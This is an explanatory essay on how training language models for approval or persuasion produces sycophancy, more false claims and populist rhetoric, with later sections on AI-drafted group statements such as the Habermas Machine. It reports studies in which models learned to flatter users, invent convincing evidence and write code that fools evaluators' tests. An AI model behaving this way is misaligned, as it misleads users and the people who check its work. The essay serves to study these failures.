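A model learns to produce whatever raises its score. If the score measures people's approval, the model learns to give clear and correct answers, which people usually prefer, but also to agree with the user and make mistakes that are hard to spot. If the score measures how much people change their opinions, the model tends to make more claims, and a larger share of them are false. Developers may not want these side effects and may not notice them, because the score keeps improving.

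### Rewarding a change of opinion

In their *Science* study of conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of training models to persuade. They trained some open models to imitate the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. They also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift the other person's opinion. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion the most.

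Choosing replies with the reward model added 2.32 points to the open models' usual effect of 7.3 points. Imitation added 0.26 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. One likely reason is that a conversation can change someone's opinion a lot simply because that person was easy to persuade, and a model learns nothing useful from copying it.

The reward model helped commercial models much less, adding 0.63 points to their usual 9.8. That figure averages one experiment with no gain and another with a gain of 0.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a commercial model's candidate replies resemble one another more. This would reduce the spread of true effects, *s* in the formula for choosing among drafts, and no judge could gain much by choosing among 12 nearly identical replies.

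The gain for open models still matters because anyone can download them. With the reward model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model persuaded people at least as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without relying on a company that might refuse to serve it.

Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search score each claim from 0 to 100, and they counted scores above 50 as accurate. The model's scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

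| Change | Persuasive effect, points | Share of claims that were accurate, points |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses an open model's replies | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Open model imitates persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o replaces the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Llama model receives an instruction to make information up | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

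Asking for facts also lowered accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. In the settings that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated would be most persuasive, with an effect of 15.9 points, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The models also made four times as many claims, so a voter would hear about seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one, and about 16 accurate ones instead of five.

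The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. Telling the Llama model to make up information did not make it more persuasive either, but this is a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. A model pushed to supply more facts may run out of well-supported ones and start adding doubtful ones.

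The false claims may still affect people. The results of *AI out-persuades expert humans* suggest that a false claim works about as well as a true one. If so, rewarding a model for persuasion doesn't discourage false claims.

### Winning votes from a simulated audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win elections among simulated voters. They gave two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the biographies of 1,024 real candidates for Congress. For each candidate, a model wrote two short campaign speeches, with instructions to be compelling but stay faithful to the biography. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 characters who each voted for one of the speeches. El and Zou trained one version of the models to imitate the winning speeches, and a second version to also predict the voters' comments.

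El and Zou then tested the trained models on 1,024 other candidates. GPT-4o checked each speech for numbers that were not in the instructions or biography, which they call disinformation, and for populist phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken".

| Model | Votes won against the untrained model | Speeches with added numbers | Speeches with populist language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 5.7% | 26.7% |
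| Qwen, trained on winners | 52.4% | 7.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen, trained on winners and comments | 53.0% | 7.2% | 29.9% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 5.1% | 23.0% |
| Llama, trained on winners | 54.2% | 6.4% | 24.5% |
| Llama, trained on winners and comments | 54.9% | 6.4% | 25.0% |

The paper's summary makes the trade-off look sharper than this. It pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, but the vote gain is from Llama, and the other two figures are from a Qwen model that gained 2.4 points. The 22.3% is a relative increase, from 5.7% to 7.0% of speeches, or about 13 more speeches out of 1,024. The standard error of such a difference is about one percentage point, so none of the four increases in added numbers would be convincing by itself.

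"Disinformation" is a strong word for what GPT-4o counted, because the count would include correct figures that the model remembered from its training. It would also miss false claims that didn't contain a number.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with voters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won more votes from this audience, between 54.0% and 57.1%, but on average they added numbers no more often than before training. Populist language rose by 14% to 25%, more than with the first audience. The evidence that competing for votes makes a model more populist is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes a model invent things.

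A simulated audience can show how a model changes when its reward comes from a judge that can't check what it reads. Here the model's speeches became more populist, although nobody had asked for that. But the experiment can't show that real voters would reward the same changes. The first audience included fictional characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. GPT-4o-mini played every character, so the training may have rewarded the style of prose that GPT-4o-mini rates highly. There was also no opponent or journalist to point out invented numbers. El and Zou suggest that real people might punish fabrications because they have other sources of information.

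The researchers tested one of their models on people, but only for advertising. Thirty-eight participants compared product descriptions and chose the trained Llama model's in 56.2% of cases, almost the same rate as the simulated customers (55.9%). That is encouraging for training on simulated customers, but it provides little evidence about elections, and choosing between two texts measures approval of a text rather than a change of opinion.

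When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini itself on campaign speeches, OpenAI's system rejected the job because of its subject, though it accepted the sales and social media tasks. Open models have no such check.

### How ratings produce sycophancy

Ordinary chatbots go through a similar process on a far larger scale, with real people as the judges. One result is sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines it more broadly, as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

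In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) were among the first to connect sycophancy with the ratings used in training. All five AI assistants they tested were sycophantic across four kinds of writing task. In existing preference data, people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

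Suppose a user asks why crime rose last year, when in fact it fell. One response gives reasons for the supposed rise, and another says that crime fell. A rater who also believes that crime rose will probably prefer the first response, and a rater who knows better may still find it friendlier. A reward model trained on many such choices gives higher scores to responses that agree with the user.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens next. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on people's ratings.) In their idealized version, training changes the probability of each answer as follows:

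new probability ∝ old probability × e^(*β* × *r*)

Here *r* is the answer's reward, and *β* is how strongly the developer optimizes for it. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and the reward model gives agreeing answers one point more than correcting ones. The odds of agreement start at 0.25. Training with *β* at 1 multiplies them by 2.72, to 0.68, so the model agrees 40% of the time. With *β* at 2, it agrees 65% of the time. If correcting answers got the extra point instead, training with *β* at 1 would reduce agreement to 8%.

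Best-of-*k* selection also makes agreement more likely. Suppose a model agrees in 20% of its answers and, as an extreme case, every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one. The best of 12 answers is then a correction only if all 12 are corrections, so the selected answer would agree 93% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies beyond agreement to any feature that is more common in high-scoring texts than in low-scoring ones, such as a populist phrase in a speech or a doubtful statistic in an argument. The developer selects for a measurement that usually goes with what they want, so selection favours everything that raises the measurement, whether or not it serves the original purpose. Selection can only amplify what the model already does some of the time, so a model that never agreed with the mistake would not learn to do so.

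Shapira and colleagues also measured how often reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief or objection to each, and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. Training on ratings thus teaches a model to correct people on most questions but to agree with their mistakes on a large minority.

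### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the withdrawn version as "overly flattering or agreeable". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer account OpenAI published a few days later, said the update had also encouraged impulsive actions and fuelled users' anger.

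The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company called this an early assessment, so the new reward may not have been the main cause.

OpenAI released the update because the results of its standard tests looked good and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went with the users' reactions. User approval was therefore part of both the reward and the test, so a model that had learned to please users would be expected to pass.

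OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user data looked good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but that may reduce only the flattery that users eventually tire of.

### Mistakes that evaluators miss

Flattery is fairly easy to recognize once someone looks for it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training for approval can also teach a model to make its mistakes harder to detect. They used two tasks with known answers, so they could measure approval and correctness separately.

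In the first task, a model with 7 billion parameters read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five paid evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, another small model wrote computer programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge whether each program worked. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

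Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model with two reward models. One predicted evaluators' judgements on this task, and the other predicted general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because students mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Change in answers approved, points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
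|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' answers were barely more correct. With the task-specific reward, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, more than if they had guessed at random. The evaluators put in no less effort than before the model's training. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests afterward.

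The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and no longer contradicted itself partway through an argument. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' tests. One of its faulty programs passed 27% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's version passed 58%. The untrained model's mistake was still easier to find because its code was tidier.

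The time limit made the evaluators easier to mislead. The passages were about 5,000 tokens long, far more than most people can read in three minutes, so the evaluators often had to rely on the model's argument. The models were also small and are now several generations old. But much of the feedback that developers collect is no more careful than the evaluators' judgments were, and a busy voter who reads a summary of a tax proposal is in much the same position.

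Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding them for correct answers. Those models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the problem comes from the gap between approval and correctness, not from reward training itself.

### Flattery and users' judgement

Sycophancy can change what people believe about their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 models on requests for advice. These included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and in every post chosen, the forum had decided that the poster had. The models still took the poster's side 51% of the time. Across all the requests, they endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did.

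Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in one of these disputes and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to take the user's side about as often as commercial models do, and another to do so less often.

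People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict rated themselves as 25% more in the right than people who talked to a non-sycophantic one. They were also 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where participants had less at stake. A warm tone made no significant difference, and neither did telling people that a human had written the reply.

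Participants preferred the chatbot that had this effect on them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in a preprint with the same title that people rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot that gave them more, and were more willing to use it again. A developer who measured only ratings and repeat visits would conclude that the sycophantic version was better.

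These experiments compared two chatbots with each other but had no comparison group that skipped the conversation, so the results can't show whether the sycophantic chatbot made people more confident or the other made them doubt themselves. They also measured what people said they would do, not whether they actually apologized.

### How much of it comes from ratings?

Approval ratings are only one cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models, including base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no post-training. Each version answered multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", where B was wrong.

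Every base model moved towards the suggested answer, and moved further when a professor suggested it than when someone described as unreliable did. This kind of deference therefore comes from the original training text, in which experts are presumably right more often, and post-training only changed its strength.

When the user objected with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", however, base models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained version gave up correct answers more often than its base model. If the objection named another answer, most post-trained models abandoned high-confidence answers almost as often as low-confidence ones, so they seemed to be complying with the user rather than weighing the evidence.

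Approval ratings can't fully explain even this. Two of the 13 versions had been trained only on example responses, not yet on preferences, and they also gave in more than their base models. The examples may already have been too accommodating. All 13 models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

Researchers at Meta have also found that people prefer agreement less strongly than the usual account implies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared preferred and rejected responses in three preference datasets.

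| Data | Who chose | Winner more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Winner less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers acting as users | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often the right response, and much of the preference for agreement appeared in cases where they were right. Chatbot Arena was a worrying exception, because the more agreeable response won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost when users made invalid claims about morals or personal relationships. In Community Alignment, the more agreeable response to such claims lost slightly more often than it won.

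That difference fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues, who expect the bias to be strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, because that person shares the misconception. Chatbot Arena users rate the answers to their own questions. But the datasets also differ in their questions and raters, so the comparison does not test the conjecture directly.

Information about the user also makes models more sycophantic, though it adds little to their ability to change people's minds. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages designed to elicit agreement with something doubtful. Adding a profile of the user before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Including an earlier conversation had a similar effect, even when it was with a different user, while a long neutral text slightly reduced agreement.

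### What reduces it?

The most direct remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false statement. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the example above, where agreement earned one extra point, the penalty is one point, and the model agrees 20% of the time, as it did before training. They have not tested their version, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-*k* selection.

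Penalizing agreement requires detecting it reliably, which is difficult when a model agrees by leaving something out. The model may also learn to agree in ways the detector misses. And a penalty that only prevents deference from increasing does not reduce the deference that Yao and colleagues found in base models.

Developers can also change whose ratings they use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative raters and checking the data for cases in which false claims win agreement. Replacing people with an AI judge is not a reliable solution. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small model using an AI judge told to reward values such as empathy and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than when the judge was told to play those values down. The researchers chose values that seemed likely to cause trouble. With randomly chosen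 values, inappropriate agreement sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

Rewarding correctness worked best in Wen and colleagues' experiments, but it requires knowing the correct answer. A developer can check whether a chatbot quotes the unemployment rate correctly, but nobody has a verified answer to whether the minimum wage should rise. On political questions, this method therefore applies to the facts in an argument, not to its conclusion, emphasis or omissions.

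### Where persuasion and approval differ

Rewards for persuasion and rewards for approval work through the same kind of selection, but they can favor opposite behavior. If a voter opposes a carbon tax, a chatbot can win a good rating by agreeing. A chatbot rewarded for increasing support for the tax gains nothing by agreeing and has to contradict the voter, which may earn it a worse rating. Training on approval could therefore make a model less likely to argue, although the flattery in Cheng and colleagues' experiments strengthened what users were already inclined to believe.

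The two rewards also fail in different ways. A chat developer uses ratings to estimate helpfulness, so a flattering answer with a high rating is a failure by the developer's own standard, and a better measure of helpfulness would fix it. A campaign that rewards changes of opinion already measures something close to what it wants. The chatbot's false claims mostly harm voters, and a more accurate measure of persuasion would only make the chatbot more persuasive. To make it truthful, the campaign would also have to reward accuracy, which it may not want to do.

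It is also much easier to win approval by agreeing when there is one reader than when there are many. A chatbot can tell both a supporter and an opponent of the carbon tax that they are right, because neither sees the other's conversation. If both have to approve the same text, agreeing with one means contradicting the other, so the model has to find common ground or be vague.

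## What does it show when people approve a statement that a model drafted for them?

Approval shows that people can accept the statement, and often that it reflects what they said. It is weaker evidence that the statement's proposal is good, especially when the system wrote many drafts and showed people the ones it predicted they would like best. The best-studied system of this kind openly selects drafts this way, because its purpose is to help people agree.

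### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built the Habermas Machine at Google DeepMind and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. It takes a group of about five people through a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

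1. Each person privately writes an opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 drafts of a "group statement".
3. A reward model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks one draft. The system repeats the process to produce several such winners.
5. The participants rate and rank the winners, and the same voting rule picks the group's choice.
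6. Each participant criticizes the chosen statement in private. The system writes revised statements, the group votes again, and everyone says whether they prefer the first statement or the revised one.

The cycle could continue, but the experiments stopped after one round of criticism, about 15 minutes into each question. Participants never talked to one another, and they knew that an algorithm wrote the statements.

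The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares drafts in pairs. A draft that would beat every other draft head-to-head wins. Tessler and colleagues chose the rule because it keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 British adults in 2023. Most came from an online recruitment site, but 200 formed a representative sample for a virtual citizens' assembly.

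The researchers compared the machine with people by making one member of each of 75 groups the mediator, with some training and a bonus for each statement that the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show how the machine would compare with a professional. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries and no more likely to include the minority's view.

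The process also brought groups closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, which is 20 points when five people split three to two. The gap grew by about 8 points on average. One person joining the majority would widen a 20-point gap to 60 points, so the average increase is equivalent to one person switching in every fifth group. The gap did not grow in 75 separately recruited groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions.

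Participants themselves reported less change, saying their view had not moved in 60% of rounds and had moved towards the group's in 30%. Yet in two-thirds of rounds they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original text did. So people often preferred the model's text to their own without thinking they had changed their minds.

The researchers also estimated how much weight the statements gave to each side, using a program that converts texts into numbers reflecting their meaning. Minorities made up 29% of group members on average and had 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% after the criticisms. However, opinion moved more often toward the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

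Those weights are averages, and they guarantee nothing to the minority in any one group. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object that the Schulze method is majoritarian. A draft that three people out of five slightly prefer wins even if the other two detest it. They propose giving minorities a veto in proportion to their size. Two people out of five, or 40% of the group, could block a draft if they both preferred the same drafts to it and those made up more than 60% of the total, which means at least ten out of 16. Chooi and colleagues tested their method only on preferences that ChatGPT had simulated.

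### What selection adds

The Habermas Machine grew out of an earlier system, which Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) describe in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. The earlier system also wrote 16 drafts and predicted how much each person would agree with each one, but it picked the draft with the highest average predicted agreement instead of simulating an election. Participants preferred its best statement to the best opinion written by another member of their group 65% of the time, though those members were stating their own views, not seeking a compromise.

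This study compared the full system with the same model writing a single draft. Selection made people agree slightly more, raising the odds of a more favourable rating by roughly 13%. Earlier training on statements that people had rated highly raised those odds by roughly 49% over a model that had only seen a few examples. The balance seems different in the Habermas Machine. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, reports that the simulated election did the most to produce statements that groups endorsed.

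### Several statements instead of one

A single statement has to suit everyone, so it may leave out whatever divides them. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, have a model write a short slate of statements that represents a population in proportion to its views. With 100 people and five statements, each statement stands for 20 people. The slate fails if at least 20 people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level, and each of them rates their assigned statement below it.

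To build the slate, the system looks for the statement and group of 20 people for which the least satisfied member is as satisfied as possible. It adds the statement to the slate, sets those 20 people aside and repeats this with the rest. Fish and colleagues proved that the resulting slate always meets their standard if the model predicts everyone's ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) called it the only method so far with a provable guarantee of representation, though Chooi and colleagues have since offered a different guarantee for single statements.

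Because real models are imperfect, Fish and colleagues also tested the method on people. GPT-4o turned 100 Americans' views on abortion into five statements, and 100 other Americans rated them. Of the raters, 84 said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", compared with 78 for a slate that GPT-4o had written in one go. The researchers assigned people to statements after seeing their ratings, which makes both slates look better, and the six-person difference could be due to chance. The largest group sharing a complaint of the kind the standard forbids had five people for the first slate and nine for the second, both well below the threshold of 20.

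### Why approval may be weak evidence

All these systems treat people's approval as the measure of success. The argument against also treating it as proof of merit has four steps:

1. Approval of a statement depends on its wording as well as its content.
2. Models can predict approval.
3. Choosing the draft with the highest predicted approval favours wording that wins approval for any reason.
4. So a high vote for that draft says less about its content than the same vote would for a draft that nobody had selected.

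Decades of polling show that wording affects people's responses, as with "welfare" and "assistance to the poor". In the Habermas Machine experiments, a statement's length affected how people ranked and rated it, although people still endorsed the machine's statements more than the human mediators' after adjusting for length. Content also matters. When Bakker and colleagues secretly left some participants' opinions out of the drafting, those participants agreed with the resulting statements about half a point less on a seven-point scale, but rated their quality about the same.

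Models can also predict approval, at least when statements differ clearly. When a person had rated two statements differently, Fish and colleagues' system put them in the right order 87% of the time. But those statements took distinct positions on abortion, and it is probably harder to predict which of two wordings of the same position people will prefer. Predicting approval doesn't require a large model. The Habermas Machine's reward model had only 1.4 billion parameters, but it did better than a much larger general-purpose model because it had learned from participants' rankings.

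Selection favours whatever wins approval, which is also how ratings can make chatbots sycophantic. The experiments don't show how much of the gain comes from wording. Bakker and colleagues found that selection raised ratings of quality as well as agreement, and they say they don't know exactly why people preferred the statements.

The earlier formula for choosing among drafts gives a rough idea of how much support the choice of wording could add. Suppose support for different wordings of one proposal varies with a standard deviation of 4 points, and predictions correlate 0.7 with actual votes. The wording with the highest predicted support out of 16 will then get about 5 points more than a random one (0.7 × 4 × 1.77), so a proposal that would have split the voters evenly gets about 55%. With 1,000 wordings, the gain is about 9 points.

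This conclusion holds when the drafts make the same proposal in different words, because selection can then improve only the wording. If the drafts also differ in content, selection favours better content too. A 70% vote is then equally good evidence about a draft's content whether it was the only draft or the best of 16, as long as the model predicts reactions to content and to wording equally well. The Habermas Machine's drafts come from the same few opinions, so they probably share much of their content, which makes a vote for the selected draft somewhat weaker evidence about its content than the same vote for a single draft.

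### Two ways to win 59 votes

When people approve a drafted statement, their votes can reflect its wording as well as the policy it describes. Suppose a town proposes a 20 mph limit on residential streets, enforced with cameras and a £100 fine. Draft A reads, "Cameras will catch drivers who exceed 20 mph on residential streets, and each will pay £100." It gets 48 votes out of 100. Draft B sets out the same rules but opens with a sentence about children crossing their own street safely, and it gets 59. The 11 extra votes come entirely from the wording. If residents had seen only Draft B, the council would have reported clear support for a plan that loses when described bluntly.

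Now suppose residents object that the plan in Draft A covers a ring road with no houses on it and fines people for a first mistake. Draft C keeps the blunt style but exempts the ring road and replaces the first fine with a warning. It also gets 59 votes, and the 11 extra votes come from the people whose objections it met. By the residents' own standards, Draft C is better than Draft A.

Rewriting all three drafts in the same plain style and holding the vote again would show whether B and C succeeded because of their style. B would fall back to 48, and C would stay at 59.

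In a similar experiment by Tessler and colleagues, participants in 50 groups wrote criticisms and then ranked revised statements from two versions of the Habermas Machine, only one of which had been given the criticisms. Participants preferred the statements that took the criticisms into account, even after an adjustment for length. Both versions could polish their wording, so the advantage probably came from what participants had said. People therefore approve of the machine's statements at least partly for their content.

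### Replies to the argument

Human drafters also choose their words to win approval. Advocates of same-sex marriage tested theirs for three years, and the mediators in the Habermas Machine experiments could earn a bonus that depended on the group's preference. Votes on poll-tested human texts therefore call for the same kind of caution as votes on machine drafts. The difference is scale, since a model can try far more wordings and predict each participant's reaction separately.

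Another reply is that participants can criticize and amend the text. The evidence above supports this, as does the extra weight minorities gained after the criticisms. But people can only object to flaws they notice. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so if a whole group is wrong about how asylum law works, the group's statement may be wrong and still win everyone's vote. The criticisms also go back to the same system, which again chooses the revision by predicted approval.

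It is harder to answer the reply that the whole point of mediation is to find words people accept. Two neighbours settling a dispute over a fence need a text that both will sign, and there may be no further fact about whether it is the right one. Tessler and colleagues similarly define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it deeply. If the goal is acceptance of this kind, approval comes close to defining success.

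People's approval of a statement isn't enough to show that the plan will work or that the group has thought the question through. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, calls the Habermas Machine's result "underdetermined", because participants' rankings can't show whether they reasoned their way to common ground or the model found a framing that all of them could tolerate. The shift in people's positions is some evidence against the second explanation, since they rated the same fixed sentence before and after, and the machine had not tailored it to them. But people can also shift their position because they learn from a statement where the group stands. Flechtner suggests measuring whether people who agree about the reasons also come to agree about the options, as researchers already do in citizens' assemblies.

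### A statement of human values

The argument matters most where people are least able to check the statement they are asked to approve. Fish and colleagues note that OpenAI and Meta have experimented with asking the public how AI systems should behave. In a more ambitious version, an AI would read what millions of people say they care about, draft a statement of human values and ask people to ratify it, so that AI systems could then follow it.

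If a large majority approved a statement that a model drafted for them, that would show they were willing to live under its words, which is evidence that a document written by a company's staff lacks. But their approval would be poor evidence that the statement captured what they value, and polished wording is only one of the reasons.

The easiest way to write a statement that everyone will approve is to make it vague. Nearly anyone can approve a sentence that calls for both freedom and safety, but people will still disagree about whether an AI system should report a user to the police. Whoever interprets the sentence then makes the choice that the voters seemed to have made. Tessler and colleagues warn that seeking endorsement from very large groups might produce short, bland statements with little substance. The Habermas Machine's statements were informative, but they were written for groups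 of five.

Voters would also find errors harder to spot. Someone can compare a group statement on the voting age with the paragraph they wrote five minutes earlier, but they can't check whether a summary of a million opinions is accurate or foresee what a sentence about values will lead a powerful system to do. Training the drafter on approval could make errors even harder to spot, as it did for Wen and colleagues' evaluators. An AI that drafts the rules for its own conduct may also have a stake in the result, which a mediator isn't supposed to have.

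The experiments had no real political stakes either. If the statement were binding, participants might misstate their opinions to shift the draft in their favour, a risk that Tessler and colleagues acknowledge. Other people might decline to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially those already sceptical of AI. If such people stayed away, a vote among the remaining participants would overstate support.

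### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

| Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Participants criticize the draft | Tested on people: they preferred revisions that used their criticisms |
| Rival drafts by other authors | Tested on people, but only for which draft they preferred |
| A drafter that does not select for approval | Tested on people: they agreed with its statements slightly less |
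| AI critics | Tested on summaries of texts, where they helped people find more flaws |
| A veto for minorities | Tested on simulated preferences |
| A delay before the vote | Indirect: much of a chatbot's effect on opinions fades within a month |
| Tracing each clause to what people said | A proposed design |

Having people vote on rival drafts addresses the problem most directly. If several writers with different aims can all polish their wording equally well, the effect of polish roughly cancels out, and the vote is better evidence of what people think of the content. This fails if one system writes all the drafts, as when the Habermas Machine's participants choose among the drafts it selected. Fish and colleagues propose putting the model's slate to a vote alongside statements that participants wrote themselves, and adopting the slate only if the votes for those statements don't reveal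 a large group that it left out.

Critics help only if they notice what the drafter missed. The evidence on summaries from Saunders and others, cited by Tessler and colleagues, is encouraging, but a flaw in a summary is easier to define than a flaw in a statement of values. AI critics may also be too similar to one another. Flechtner had groups of five AI agents discuss topics from real citizens' assemblies, and the agents' views varied only about a third as much as the citizens' had. Mixing models from different companies raised that to about half. A panel of critics should therefore include people who expect to lose from the proposal.

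A delay gives enthusiasm time to fade and opponents time to reply. But the ballot will use the same carefully chosen words, so waiting does little unless voters also see the proposal described in other ways.

Using a drafter that has not learned from approval would remove the selection for approval. Bakker and colleagues' single-draft model does this only partly. Nobody picked its statement by predicted agreement, but it had still learned from highly rated text, as have nearly all commercial chatbots. Their experiment also shows only how much the safeguard lowers approval. To measure its benefit, researchers would need a test of merit other than approval, such as whether people still stand by a statement after seeing how it applies to hard cases.

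Zaghouani (2026) combines several of these ideas in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*. Participants could see which contributions each clause is based on, challenge clauses that misrepresent them and veto the result. The system would test each link by deleting a contribution and checking whether the clause changed. Every draft would also have to list the conflicts it leaves unresolved, making vagueness harder to hide.

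A model can also help people deliberate without drafting anything for them. In an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups, Revel (2026, *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*) had a chatbot ask some participants to think through their own views before the discussion. Their groups then argued better than groups that had not reflected (by 0.31 standard deviations) and groups that had reflected unaided (by 0.27). The benefit was largest where members disagreed. A chatbot could still steer people through the questions it asks, but the group would write its own words, and nobody would have selected those words for the votes they were predicted to win.
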